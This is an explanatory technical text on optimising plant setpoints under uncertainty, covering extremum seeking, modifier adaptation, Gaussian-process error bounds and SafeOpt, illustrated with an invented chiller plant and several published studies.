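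Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, tested an automated version of EVOP on a badminton-playing robot, adjusting its speed and acceleration. The robot used 5% less energy than with its existing energy-saving settings and still reached the shuttlecock in time. Rutten also compared EVOP in simulations with the simplex method, which needs only one more test point than there are settings and typically replaces the worst point with its mirror image on the other side of the remaining points. Simplex did better when there was little noise, while EVOP did better with substantial noise or more than three settings. The number of combinations in EVOP doubles with each added setting, from 8 for three to 64 for six, but testing a well-chosen fraction of them considerably reduced the total number of measurements.

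Despite these results, few plants use the method. Canadian Plastics, a trade magazine, reports that a single phase can take several weeks of production. Rutten cites a 1974 survey in which the most common reason for avoiding EVOP was reluctance to disturb a working process. Supervisors who agreed to it tended to insist on the smallest measurable changes, which by the inverse-square rule made the tests too long to be practical.

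### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking replaces the separate test points with a continuous slow wave. The controller adds a sine wave, called a dither, to its current best setpoint ŝ:

s(t) = ŝ + a·sin(ωt)

If the plant keeps up with the wave, its power is approximately

P(ŝ) + P′(ŝ)·a·sin(ωt)

where P′ is the slope of the power curve. The controller multiplies the measured power by sin(ωt) and averages over whole waves. The constant term averages to zero, and sin² averages to one half, which leaves

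(a/2)·P′(ŝ)

The controller now has the slope without a model. It integrates the negative of this average, as a PI controller integrates its error, and so moves ŝ slowly in the direction that lowers the power.

At 26 °C the chiller plant's slope is 16 kW per degree, so a dither of 0.5 °C makes the power rise and fall by about 8 kW in step with the setpoint. Below 22 °C the power would fall as the setpoint rose, so the average of the dither multiplied by the power would change sign. That average is zero at 22 °C, where the dither continues and raises the power by a mean of 0.25 kW.

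Because of the noise, the same inverse-square rule applies here. With this dither, the estimated slope is two standard errors from zero after about three hours of readings at 26 °C and 50 hours at 23 °C. Switching the setpoint abruptly between the same two extremes would take half as long, because a sine wave spends much of its time between them. But a sine wave makes it easy to filter out disturbances slower or faster than the dither.

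The method works only if the wave is slow compared with the plant's response, and ŝ has to move more slowly still. If the power lags a quarter of a wave behind the setpoint, the average is zero whatever the slope. With a longer lag, the average has the wrong sign and the controller moves the setpoint towards higher power. Plants that take hours to settle need an even slower wave, so the method is slow on them. *ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) describes the convergence of gradient-based schemes like this one on such plants as often prohibitively slow.

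The basic method has no constraints. An engineer can add a lower limit on ŝ, which must leave room for the dither. With a 30 kPa reserve in the chiller plant and a dither of 0.5 °C, the limit is 22 °C. Adding a penalty to the measured cost as the margin shrinks makes the controller less likely to approach the trip, but does not prevent it from doing so.

According to *Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026), the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed the scheme for electric railways in 1922, but it had no rigorous stability proof for general nonlinear plants until 2000. The proof, by Miroslav Krstic and Hsin-Hsiung Wang, shows that the plant converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, which the engineer can make as small as desired by adjusting the dither. A smaller dither gives a weaker signal, so the extra precision takes longer to reach. *Extremum Seeking Control with Attenuated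 Steady-State Oscillations* (2020) proposes reducing the dither to zero as the measured slope vanishes. In the chiller plant, this would save only 0.25 kW, and the controller would lose track of a drifting optimum.

### A trial at a Singapore shopping centre

Vu, Keating and colleagues (2018), in *Energy Optimization of an In-Service Building Chiller Plant via Extremum Seeking Control*, tested the method on the four chillers that cool the Chinatown Point mall and its offices. Their controller adjusted the flow of condenser water, which the team judged would disrupt the building least, although other setpoints had more potential for savings. The dither was 115 US gallons a minute, with a period of about seven minutes. A filter removed slower changes in power, such as those caused by the building's changing load, before the controller estimated the slope.

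Whenever a chiller started or stopped, the controller suspended the search for 25 minutes to let the transient pass, and kept the flow proportional to the cooling load. It also did not search when fewer than three chillers were running.

The plant ran on its old, expert-tuned settings from Monday to Wednesday and used extremum seeking on Thursday and Friday. To compare the two, Vu and colleagues fitted equations that predicted power from cooling load, temperature and humidity.

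| Chillers running | Change in flow (gallons a minute) | Estimated saving | Saving minus the equations' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about −300 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | about −700 | 2.0–2.4% | 1.0–1.5% |

The expert had tuned the old settings for four chillers, so it makes sense that the controller found more to improve with three. Subtracting the full prediction error is a harsh test, since random errors partly cancel in an average. But the trial compared two days with three others, and a consistent difference between the two groups of days would not cancel. The saving with three chillers is fairly convincing, but the saving with four could easily have another cause.

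### Real-time optimisation with a wrong model

When engineers have a model of a plant's economics, real-time optimisation can make larger moves than a search that uses only the local slope. In the usual two-step version, the software adjusts the model's parameters to match readings taken once the plant has settled, then recalculates the setpoints. It repeats this every few hours or days.

As with the heated tank, refitting can leave the model wrong. Suppose the chiller plant's model is

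M(s) = c + 3(s − 24)²

and the software adjusts only c. It can match the measured power exactly at every visit and still recommend 24 °C for ever, because c does not affect where the minimum is. The plant would use 408 kW instead of 400.

Modifier adaptation corrects the model's value and its slope at the current setpoint s_k, using measurements from the plant. The software then minimises

M(s) + [P(s_k) − M(s_k)] + [P′(s_k) − M′(s_k)]·(s − s_k)

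At 26 °C the plant's slope is 16 kW per degree and the model's is 12, so the correction adds 4 kW per degree. The corrected model has its minimum at 23.3 °C. Updating the correction with new measurements there moves the minimum to 22.4 °C, and repeating the process moves it to 22.1 °C. The model still doesn't match the plant as a whole, but its errors no longer determine where the search ends.

This is because the corrected model always has the same slope as the plant at s_k. If the software recommends staying at s_k, and no constraint is holding it there, both slopes are zero. The software corrects each constraint's value and slope in the same way, so if the procedure settles at a point where a constraint is active, that point also meets the plant's optimality conditions. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, by Marchetti, Francois and colleagues, reviews many versions of the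 method. These results hold "upon convergence", and the procedure may not converge.

A model that is too flat shows the danger. With 0.8(s − 24)² in place of 3(s − 24)², the same correction at 26 °C gives a recommendation of 16 °C, four degrees beyond the trip. Engineers therefore filter the steps by moving only a fraction K of the recommended distance:

s_{k+1} = s_k + K·(s* − s_k)

where s* is the recommended setpoint. With K = 0.1 the first move is to 25 °C, and the remaining distance to 22 °C shrinks by a quarter with each further step.

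Correcting the constraints reduces the risk of a trip but does not remove it. If the model wrongly predicts that the pressure margin falls by 12 kPa per degree, correcting only its value at 26 °C would predict a margin of 72 kPa at 22 °C, where the real margin is 40 kPa. Correcting the slope as well gives the right answer because this margin changes linearly with temperature. With a curved constraint, the correction is accurate only near the current setpoint. The plant can therefore violate a limit on the way to an optimum that respects it, so back-off and small filtered steps are still necessary.

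### The cost of measuring the slope

Modifier adaptation needs the plant's slope with respect to every setpoint it adjusts. The simplest way to get it is to move each setpoint a little and wait for the plant to settle, which takes as long as the tests calculated above. The slope does not have to be exact. In the chiller plant, an error of 1 kW per degree makes the search stop 0.25 °C from the optimum, where the plant uses only 0.125 kW more than it would at the optimum.

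*Real-time Optimization with Estimation of Experimental Gradients* (Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin) develops a "dual" version for plants whose slopes must be estimated from experiments. *Persistently Exciting Online Feedback Optimization Controller with Minimal Perturbations* (Gude, Zagorowska and Imsland, 2025) uses a related feedback method that adds only as much variation as it needs to estimate the slopes. In a simulation of oil and gas production with a shared, costly resource, this controller earned 1.4% more profit than one that added none. A controller that added random variation earned the same profit but disturbed the inputs more.

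The other major drawback is having to wait for a steady state. *Use of Transient Measurements for Static Real-Time Optimization* describes a form of modifier adaptation that uses readings taken while the plant is still settling and can reach the optimum in a single transient. Matias, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Steady-state Real-time Optimization Using Transient Measurements on an Experimental Rig*, tested a different method on a laboratory rig that imitates a network of subsea oil wells. Their software continually fits a dynamic model to the transient readings and uses the fitted parameters in a steady-state model to calculate the setpoints. It can optimise as often as the operator likes, but it needs a dynamic model that describes the transients well.

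### False optima and changing plants

Neural networks can be used in place of a hand-built economic model. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested them on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The plant had one clear optimum, and the training data covered the optimiser's whole search range. One kind of network replaced only the unknown reaction rates in a physical model and had a validation error of about 2%. The other kind replaced the entire reactor model and had an error of about 5%.

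Both kinds of model produced many false optima. Following the worst recommendations would have cost almost 30% of the plant's profit with the partly physical model and more than 50% with the other. A conventional model with the correct form of rate equation lost only 1.3%, even though it used about 0.25% of the data and its readings contained 1% noise. The partly physical networks matched the measured concentrations closely even when their reaction rates were inaccurate, so validation did not reveal the problem, as was also the case for the simulated houses.

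Modifier adaptation would catch some of these errors, since it checks the plant's slope at every step. But it also requires the model's cost to curve upwards at the plant's optimum. If it curves downwards, the corrected model has a peak where the plant has its lowest cost, and the search cannot settle there. Dake and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee the right curvature. Faulwasser and Bonvin, in *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*, correct the curvature too. This also lets the software check whether it has reached a local optimum, but measuring curvature takes still more experiments.

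A change in the plant can make a good model unsafe. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure over a solid that adsorbs the carbon dioxide. When the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, methane purity at the existing setpoints fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The optimiser could not respond because its neural network had no input for feed composition. Retraining the network on 43 samples from around the current operating point restored an acceptable optimum with 90.3% purity. For each sample, the simulated unit had to run until its cycles became repeatable, which can take tens to hundreds of cycles. A real plant would have made off-specification gas for at least part of that time.

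In another test, the adsorbent gradually lost capacity. Rebello and colleagues summed the relative deviations of purity from its value after the last optimisation, and retrained the network when the total grew too large. This detected the drift before purity violated its limit. But retraining on samples spread over the range of capacities the adsorbent had yet to reach produced setpoints that violated the constraints, while retraining on samples taken at the final capacity produced setpoints that kept purity above 92.4% once the unit had settled. To collect those samples, an operator would have to forecast the final capacity or wait until the decline stopped.

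### Why the search can stop too early

All these methods rely on the slope near the current operating point. If the cost curve has two valleys, the search normally settles in the one where it started, because small moves out of it raise the cost. A larger step may cross the ridge between them but takes the plant closer to its limits. Modifier adaptation can make a large jump when the model predicts a better valley, but its guarantee covers only the local conditions at the point where it settles.

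Some better operating points do not lie on the curve. For example, running a different number of chillers changes the whole relation between setpoint and power. Vu and colleagues' controller could not find a better combination of machines because a fixed schedule determined how many ran. Rutten recommends finding the right region with offline experiments, then refining it with small moves on the full-scale plant. Where offline experiments are impossible, a Gaussian-process search can include distant setpoints. Krishnamoorthy's version searches over the setpoints of feedback loops that enforce the constraints.

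## Estimating how wrong the model may be

Small moves keep a search close to setpoints already tried on the plant. To go further, a controller needs an estimate of how far its predictions may be from the truth at a setpoint where it has no readings. Lu and colleagues' ε provided such an estimate only for linear plants. For nonlinear plants, many safety guarantees rely on an error bound from Gaussian processes.

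### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of an unknown function f at any set of points as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v²·exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here v is the typical size of f, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points can be before their values have little to do with each other. After some noisy readings y, the best estimate of f at a new point x and the variance of that estimate are

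μ(x) = cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c

K holds the covariances among the tested points, c holds the covariances between x and the tested points, and λ is the variance of the noise. The second formula does not include the readings y, so for a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the controller has tested. A surprising reading therefore does not increase the estimated uncertainty.

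In the invented chiller plant, suppose an engineer expects the pressure margin to fall by 15 kPa per degree from its present 120 kPa, when it really falls by 20. Let f be the difference between the real margin and the engineer's estimate, with v = 20 kPa, ℓ = 3 °C and noise of 2 kPa. After one accurate reading at 26 °C and another at 25 °C, the model gives these results in kPa:

| Setpoint (°C) | Real margin | Predicted margin | σ | Predicted − 2σ | Predicted − 4σ |
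|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80 | 82.1 | 4.7 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| 23 | 60 | 65.6 | 8.9 | 47.8 | 29.9 |
| 22 | 40 | 51.1 | 13.2 | 24.6 | −1.8 |
| 21 | 20 | 37.8 | 16.5 | 4.8 | −28.3 |

Further from the data, the model falls back on the engineer's estimate and its predictions become too optimistic, but σ also grows. If the owner wants at least 30 kPa in reserve, a controller that subtracts 2σ from the prediction can go to 23 °C, while one that subtracts 4σ has to stop at 24 °C and miss a saving of 6 kW.

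### What β contains

The number of standard deviations to subtract is called β. A safety guarantee needs a β for which

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

holds at every x and at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a much stronger requirement than an ordinary 95% interval, which concerns one point. A controller that looks for the cheapest permitted setpoint checks many points, and an error at any of them could mislead it. If each of 20 setpoints had an independent 2.5% chance of a dangerously optimistic lower limit, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Neighbouring setpoints share much of their error, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2.5%.

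Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the formulas for β. The most widely used one is

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the noise. Extreme noise values must be no more common than they would be under a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ is the most information about f that could be obtained from the number of readings taken so far, if they were taken in the best places. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of its complexity.

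Since γ is awkward to calculate, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version that uses the actual test points:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

With the chiller plant's two readings and δ = 1%, the second term is 4.04, which is enough to rule out 23 °C even before the controller adds B.

B is the troublesome part. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by splitting f into basic shapes φⱼ, from smooth to rapidly varying, so that f = Σ wⱼφⱼ. Its square is then

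‖f‖² = Σ wⱼ²/κⱼ

where κⱼ is the weight that the kernel gives to shape j. Rapidly varying shapes have small weights, so even a little of one adds a lot to the norm.

No instrument measures the real function's norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical limit on it from realistic engineering knowledge except in trivial cases. It cannot be read from the fitted curve either. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the fitted curve has a smaller norm than the real function.

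Strictly, the bound does not apply even to the invented plant, because the engineer's error there is a straight line, which has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel. Functions with finite norms can match the line as closely as desired over the working range, but a closer match requires a larger B. B must be at least 1 in any case, because f reaches 20 kPa at 22 °C and can never exceed B·v. This raises β to at least 5.04 and lowers the limit at 23 °C to 20.6 kPa.

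### What happens when β is 2

Most experimenters avoid the problem by choosing a constant for β. SafeOpt is a popular algorithm that tests only points whose lower limit is acceptable. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of it they knew of set β by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not apply to these implementations, even if they have worked well in practice.

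To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitted the model with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the real function was outside the interval at one or more points for an average of 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was larger than this average, so the interval was reliable for some functions and very unreliable for others.

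They then ran the search itself 10,000 times on each function, for 20 steps each time, and counted the runs that tested an unsafe point. For runs that used a B rather than a fixed β, the failure rate was supposed to be at most 1%.

| Setting | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
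| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz limit instead | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Performance is the value of the best point found, on a scale from 0 at the safety limit to 100% at the true optimum.

With the correct B there were no violations, but almost a third of the runs could not begin to explore. The theorem allowed 10,000 failures in a million runs and none occurred, so the bound was far more cautious than necessary for these functions. Doubling B as a precaution stopped two-thirds of the runs. People prefer β = 2 because it explores well and usually causes no harm, but the risk is concentrated in a minority of functions. An engineer cannot tell in advance whether the plant's function is one of them, so success on other plants is weak evidence that β = 2 will be safe on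 this one.

The published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that algorithms of this kind behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure hard safety. That may be acceptable for a chiller whose trip interrupts cooling for an hour, but it is not acceptable for a reactor. β also cannot be tuned safely on the plant, because it is supposed to make the first tests safe.

### Wrong kernels

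All these runs used the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also tried a length scale four times too long, with the correct B, and found violations in roughly a tenth of the runs. (They report 12.57% overall but 9.43% for the worst function, and these figures cannot both be right.) Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale made almost no difference.

The chiller plant shows why the length scale matters. If the engineer chooses ℓ = 12 °C instead of 3 °C, the same two readings give a σ of 5.1 kPa at 22 °C instead of 13.2 kPa. With β = 2, the lower limit on the margin is then 43 kPa, which is above the real margin of 40 kPa. At 21 °C the limit is 24.4 kPa and the real margin is 20 kPa. Choosing a long length scale means assuming that the engineer's estimate is wrong by nearly the same amount everywhere, and σ is smaller only because of this assumption.

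Software normally fits the length scale to the data, but the theorem assumes a fixed kernel and then no longer applies. Early data from a small region are also a poor guide to how the function behaves elsewhere. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning the model's settings from offline data instead of choosing them by hand. This could suit a company with many similar chillers, if the new one really is similar.

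### Lipschitz limits

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to take safety away from the GP. Their algorithm, LoSBO, still uses a GP to decide which test looks most useful, but it decides what is safe from two other numbers. The Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope the function can have, and E is the largest possible measurement error. After a reading y at x₀, the true value at x is at least

y − E − L·|x − x₀|

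If this is above the safety limit, x is safe. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic whenever L and E are correct. β becomes a tuning parameter that can affect efficiency but not safety.

Suppose a chiller engineer is sure that the margin never changes by more than L = 25 kPa per degree and that readings are within 2 kPa of the true margin. The reading of 100 kPa at 25 °C then allows any setpoint down to 22.3 °C, which is lower than the GP with a valid β would go. With L = 40, the limit is 23.3 °C. If the engineer sets L at 15, the controller may go down to 20.5 °C, where the margin is only 9 kPa.

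A wrong L is therefore as dangerous as a wrong B, but an engineer can reason about L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physics or a high-fidelity simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from plant data is harder because the tests must themselves be safe. Some plants have no finite L, for example where power jumps when a second chiller starts.

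The experiments favoured LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do on a real plant. They also have no proof that LoSBO finds good points, and they suspect that it explores poorly on some unusual functions, although they encountered none. Near the limit, noise can push a reading below it even when the true value is acceptable. Protective equipment acts on the reading, so this can cause a trip. Doubling E avoids this.

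### Estimating the norm and tightening the bound

Other researchers have tried to repair the GP bound. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed estimating B from the data, and Tokmak and colleagues developed the idea further. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards as many of the largest norms as the chosen risk allows and uses the largest remaining one as B. The estimate becomes tighter as readings accumulate.

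The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tested unsafe points when the assumed bound B was 1 and failed to find the optimum in time when B was 25. The new method found the optimum of the same function without testing any unsafe points. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

The proof assumes that the real function behaves like another random draw from the program's collection. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that generates real functions, so the assumption is a form of prior belief. The method replaces a guess about a single number with a guess about how to generate functions. The guarantee is also modest, since at the settings they used it is an 89% chance of no violation during a run, with 99% confidence.

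They also propose calculating separate norms for small regions around the tested points. Functions often become irregular in the unsafe region, for instance where a control loop loses stability. A single B for the whole range must be large enough to cover that irregularity, which makes the controller too cautious everywhere else.

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, reduce a different source of caution. The usual β multiplies everything by σ, including the allowance for noise. But σ is large in unexplored regions because data are missing there, and that has little to do with noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(x) = Σ hᵢyᵢ, so noise can affect it only through the weights hᵢ. Their bound has the form

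|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ̃(x) + β′R·‖h(x)‖ + Δ

where σ̃ is σ with the noise's contribution removed, β′ depends on the confidence required, and Δ is a small allowance for checking a grid of points instead of all of them.

At 22 °C in the chiller plant, the old formula allows 53 kPa for noise alone. If the controller chooses among 100 setpoints, the same reasoning gives about 20 kPa for the current two readings. In Teutsch and colleagues' simulated control problem, the controller found a permitted action in many more states with the new bound than with a standard older one, and at lower cost. The new bound also extends to noise that is correlated in time or has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, both of which are common in plants.

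Better bounds can reduce unnecessary caution, but they can't supply missing facts about the plant, and Teutsch and colleagues still assume that B and the kernel are known. They also treat the test points as fixed, whereas an exploring controller chooses each test based on earlier noisy readings. The older bounds explicitly allow for this, so anyone using the new one for exploration should check that it still holds. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) offers another new error bound for Gaussian noise, and *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) derives tighter ones for particular kernels.

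### Drift, biased sensors and missing constraints

The bound also assumes that f stays the same. If a condenser fouls, old readings no longer match the plant's behavior, but they still keep σ small. Both SafeOpt and LoSBO keep every point they have certified, so a setpoint that was safe in spring remains on the list in autumn even if it is no longer safe. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) address this with TVSafeOpt, whose kernel covers time as well as the setpoint, so old readings gradually lose their influence.

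In the chiller example, σ at the tested setpoint is 2 kPa just after a reading. If the engineer believes that f today has a correlation of only 0.9 with f at the time of the reading, σ rises to 8.9 kPa. The controller then has to move back to a safer setpoint or measure again, which seems right, but somebody must still estimate how fast f drifts. A sudden change, such as a sticking valve, would violate the assumption of gradual drift.

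A biased sensor does more damage than a noisy one, because the theorem requires noise with a known average. If the pressure sensor reads 10 kPa too high, then after 100 readings at one setpoint, σ there is about 0.2 kPa, and even with β = 5 the interval extends only 1 kPa either side of a value that is wrong by 10 kPa. More data narrow the interval further around the wrong value. Luo and colleagues' mismatched thermometers show that such errors occur on working plants. A Lipschitz limit can allow for bias if E includes it. Raising E from 2 to 12 kPa would raise the chiller's lowest allowed temperature from 22.3 °C to 22.7 °C.

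No choice of β protects against a constraint that is missing from the model. If the engineer has modelled power and refrigerant pressure but not the vibration of the tower fans at high speed, the controller can respect every stated limit with high probability and still run a fan fast enough to shake it loose. Operators and hazard reviewers have to find such constraints. They also miss some, so the plant still needs its independent trips.

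### Ensembles and conformal calibration

GPs become slow with large data sets, because the time the standard calculation takes grows with the cube of the number of readings. Engineers often use neural networks instead and estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble. They train perhaps five or ten networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and use the spread of the predictions as σ. This is easy to do and works with many variables.

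The spread measures how much the networks disagree, so it can be small even when their error is large. If five networks predict margins of 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 kPa at 22 °C, their standard deviation is 1.6 kPa, but the real margin could still be 40 kPa. Networks of the same design trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. For example, every member of an ensemble trained on Google's server-floor logs could have missed the effect of the water valve in the same way.

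Usually no theorem links an ensemble's spread to its error. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) proves that GP quantities can bound the errors of some non-GP models, but it assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real process.

Conformal calibration turns any model's uncertainty, σ, into an interval with a known success rate. The engineer sets aside n readings that the model has not seen and calculates a score, |error|/σ, for each one. The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and multiplies σ by the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable failure rate. With 99 readings and α = 5%, this is the 95th score. If that score is 3.1, the interval around the model's prediction, μ, is μ ± 3.1σ.

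The method requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. It doesn't need B, a correct kernel or any assumption about the shape of the noise. The success rate is an average over such cases, so the interval may fail often in hot weather if it rarely fails in mild weather. A low failure rate also requires many calibration readings, at least 999 for α = 0.1%.

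| Method | What the engineer must supply | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| GP bound | Kernel, B, noise level | All points covered at once, with probability 1 − δ |
| Lipschitz limit | L and the largest measurement error | All points covered with certainty |
| Ensemble | Varied training data | No general guarantee |
| Conformal calibration | Fresh readings like the future ones | A share 1 − α of future cases covered on average |

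Exploration deliberately violates the conformal requirement because it seeks conditions unlike those in the records. Conformal calibration is therefore better suited to checking a model under familiar operating conditions than to approving a move outside them.

### What interval coverage can check

Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's intervals. An engineer can measure it by comparing the intervals with readings the model was not trained on. If 95% intervals contain only 70 of 100 new readings, σ is too small. This simple check often reveals problems. Tonini and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from a popular kernel had only 34% coverage. They recommend checking coverage regularly, and they multiply σ by a factor that restores 95% coverage on held-out data.

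With 100 independent readings and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage typically varies by about two percentage points, and by more if the readings are close together in time. Very wide intervals cover everything, so the engineer should check their width too. Only errors in the dangerous direction matter for a trip, so it makes sense to count those separately. Even perfect 95% coverage allows one point in 20 to fall outside its interval, whereas the GP bound is supposed to hold at all points together.

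Good coverage in the explored region is also weak evidence of good coverage where the controller would go next. Between 25 and 26 °C, the chiller model with the wrong length scale of 12 °C passes the check, because the real margin is inside the 2σ interval at every setpoint. At 24, 23 and 22 °C, the real margin is outside the interval every time. The better model, with ℓ = 3 °C, also passes between 25 and 26 °C, so the check cannot distinguish between the two models where there is data. They differ only in how fast their uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

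The controller makes this problem worse because it tends to choose operating conditions where the model's errors make an action look good, as MPC did in Raisch and colleagues' simulated houses.

The engineer can reduce the risk by testing the model at each move. Before the chiller goes from 25 to 24 °C, the model with ℓ = 12 °C predicts that the average of 25 new readings will be between 80.4 and 90.8 kPa. The real margin is 80 kPa, so the average will probably fall just below that range. The engineer would then have evidence, with 80 kPa of margin left, that the length scale is wrong. If the controller had gone straight to 21 °C, the same evidence would have come with only 20 kPa left.

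## Bayesian search for setpoints inside a growing safe set

The engineer at the chiller plant chose each new setpoint by hand and checked the model after every move. Bayesian optimisation automates both jobs. It fits a Gaussian process to the readings, uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test, and refits the model with the result. Because the model covers the whole range of setpoints, the search can jump to a distant one instead of following the local slope. An unrestricted search would eventually test a setpoint that trips the chiller. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt to prevent this.

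### One round of SafeOpt

The plant's staff first supply a safe seed, one or more setpoints they already know to be safe. For the chiller plant this is 26 °C. Suppose the controller has since tested 25 and 24 °C, β is 2, and the pressure margin must stay above zero because the chiller trips at zero. The controller's model is less certain than the earlier one. Each ± below is one standard deviation.

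| Setpoint (°C) | Margin (kPa) | Margin − 2σ | Power (kW) | Power ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 120 ± 2 | 116 | 432 ± 1 | 430–434 |
| 25 | 100 ± 2 | 96 | 418 ± 1 | 416–420 |
| 24 | 80 ± 2 | 76 | 408 ± 1 | 406–410 |
| 23 | 60 ± 15 | 30 | 402 ± 5 | 392–412 |
| 21.5 | 30 ± 25 | −20 | 401 ± 8 | 385–417 |

The safe set contains every setpoint whose lower bound on the margin is at least zero. At 23 °C the bound is 60 − 2·15 = 30 kPa, so the controller may test there even though the plant has never run that cold. At 21.5 °C the bound is 30 − 2·25 = −20 kPa, so the controller may not test there.

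Within the safe set, the algorithm marks the setpoints that might use the least power. At 24 °C the plant should use no more than 410 kW. The lowest plausible figures at 25 and 26 °C are 416 and 430 kW, so the algorithm rules out both and keeps 23 and 24 °C.

The algorithm also marks setpoints where a test might enlarge the safe set. For each certified setpoint, it assumes the most favourable plausible reading and checks whether that would certify any new setpoint. At 23 °C that reading is 90 kPa, which would raise the prediction at 21.5 °C enough to certify that setpoint. Another reading at 24 °C would add too little to certify a new one, because the controller has already estimated the margin there to within 4 kPa.

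SafeOpt then tests 23 °C, the marked setpoint with the widest interval. Widths in kPa and kW are not comparable, so *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) suggests dividing each width by the model's spread for that quantity before any tests. If the search stopped now, the controller would choose 24 °C, because the worst plausible power there is 410 kW, compared with 412 kW at 23 °C.

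The test at 23 °C determines whether the next round may try 21.5 °C. If the model's errors at the two setpoints have a correlation of 0.92 and the reading has 2 kPa of noise, the test cuts the standard deviation at 21.5 °C from 25 to about 10 kPa. A reading of 60 kPa leaves the prediction at 21.5 °C at 30 kPa and raises the lower bound to 10 kPa, so the next round may go there. A reading of 50 kPa would lower the prediction to 15 kPa and put the bound at −5 kPa, so 21.5 °C would remain forbidden. An owner who insists on a 30 kPa reserve could never certify 21.5 °C, because the real margin there is exactly 30 kPa and some uncertainty always remains.

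### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues' original version instead enlarges the safe set with a Lipschitz constant L. If a certified setpoint has a lower bound of 76 kPa and L is 40 kPa per degree, every setpoint within 1.9 °C is also safe. The controller could then go from 24 °C down to 22.1 °C. With L = 25 it could go down to 21 °C, which would allow the test at 21.5 °C that the GP bounds rule out. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the GP bounds alone because they consider a kernel more intuitive to specify than L.

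The theorem for the original version promises two things with probability at least 1 − δ. Every test is safe, and after enough tests the algorithm has found a setpoint within ε of the best one that it could safely reach. The number of tests t is enough when

t/(β²γ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/ε²

where N is the number of safely reachable setpoints, γ the maximum information gain and C a constant that depends on the noise. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many tests.

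Both guarantees need a valid error bound, and the one in the 2015 theorem is extremely conservative. With ten readings, δ = 1% and γ of only 1, its formula gives a β above 300. In the chiller plant, the lower bound at 24 °C would be below −500 kPa even after the test at that temperature. Later formulas are much tighter, but the theorem's number of tests is still more useful as evidence that the search ends than as an estimate of how long it takes.

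### Why it tests setpoints that look expensive

A simpler method applies optimism under uncertainty inside the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions of two variables, using 100 random starting points for each function. After 100 tests, SafeOpt had come closer on average to the best reachable value. The optimistic method sometimes stopped at a local optimum because it did not test the poor points at the edge of the safe set that led to better ones.

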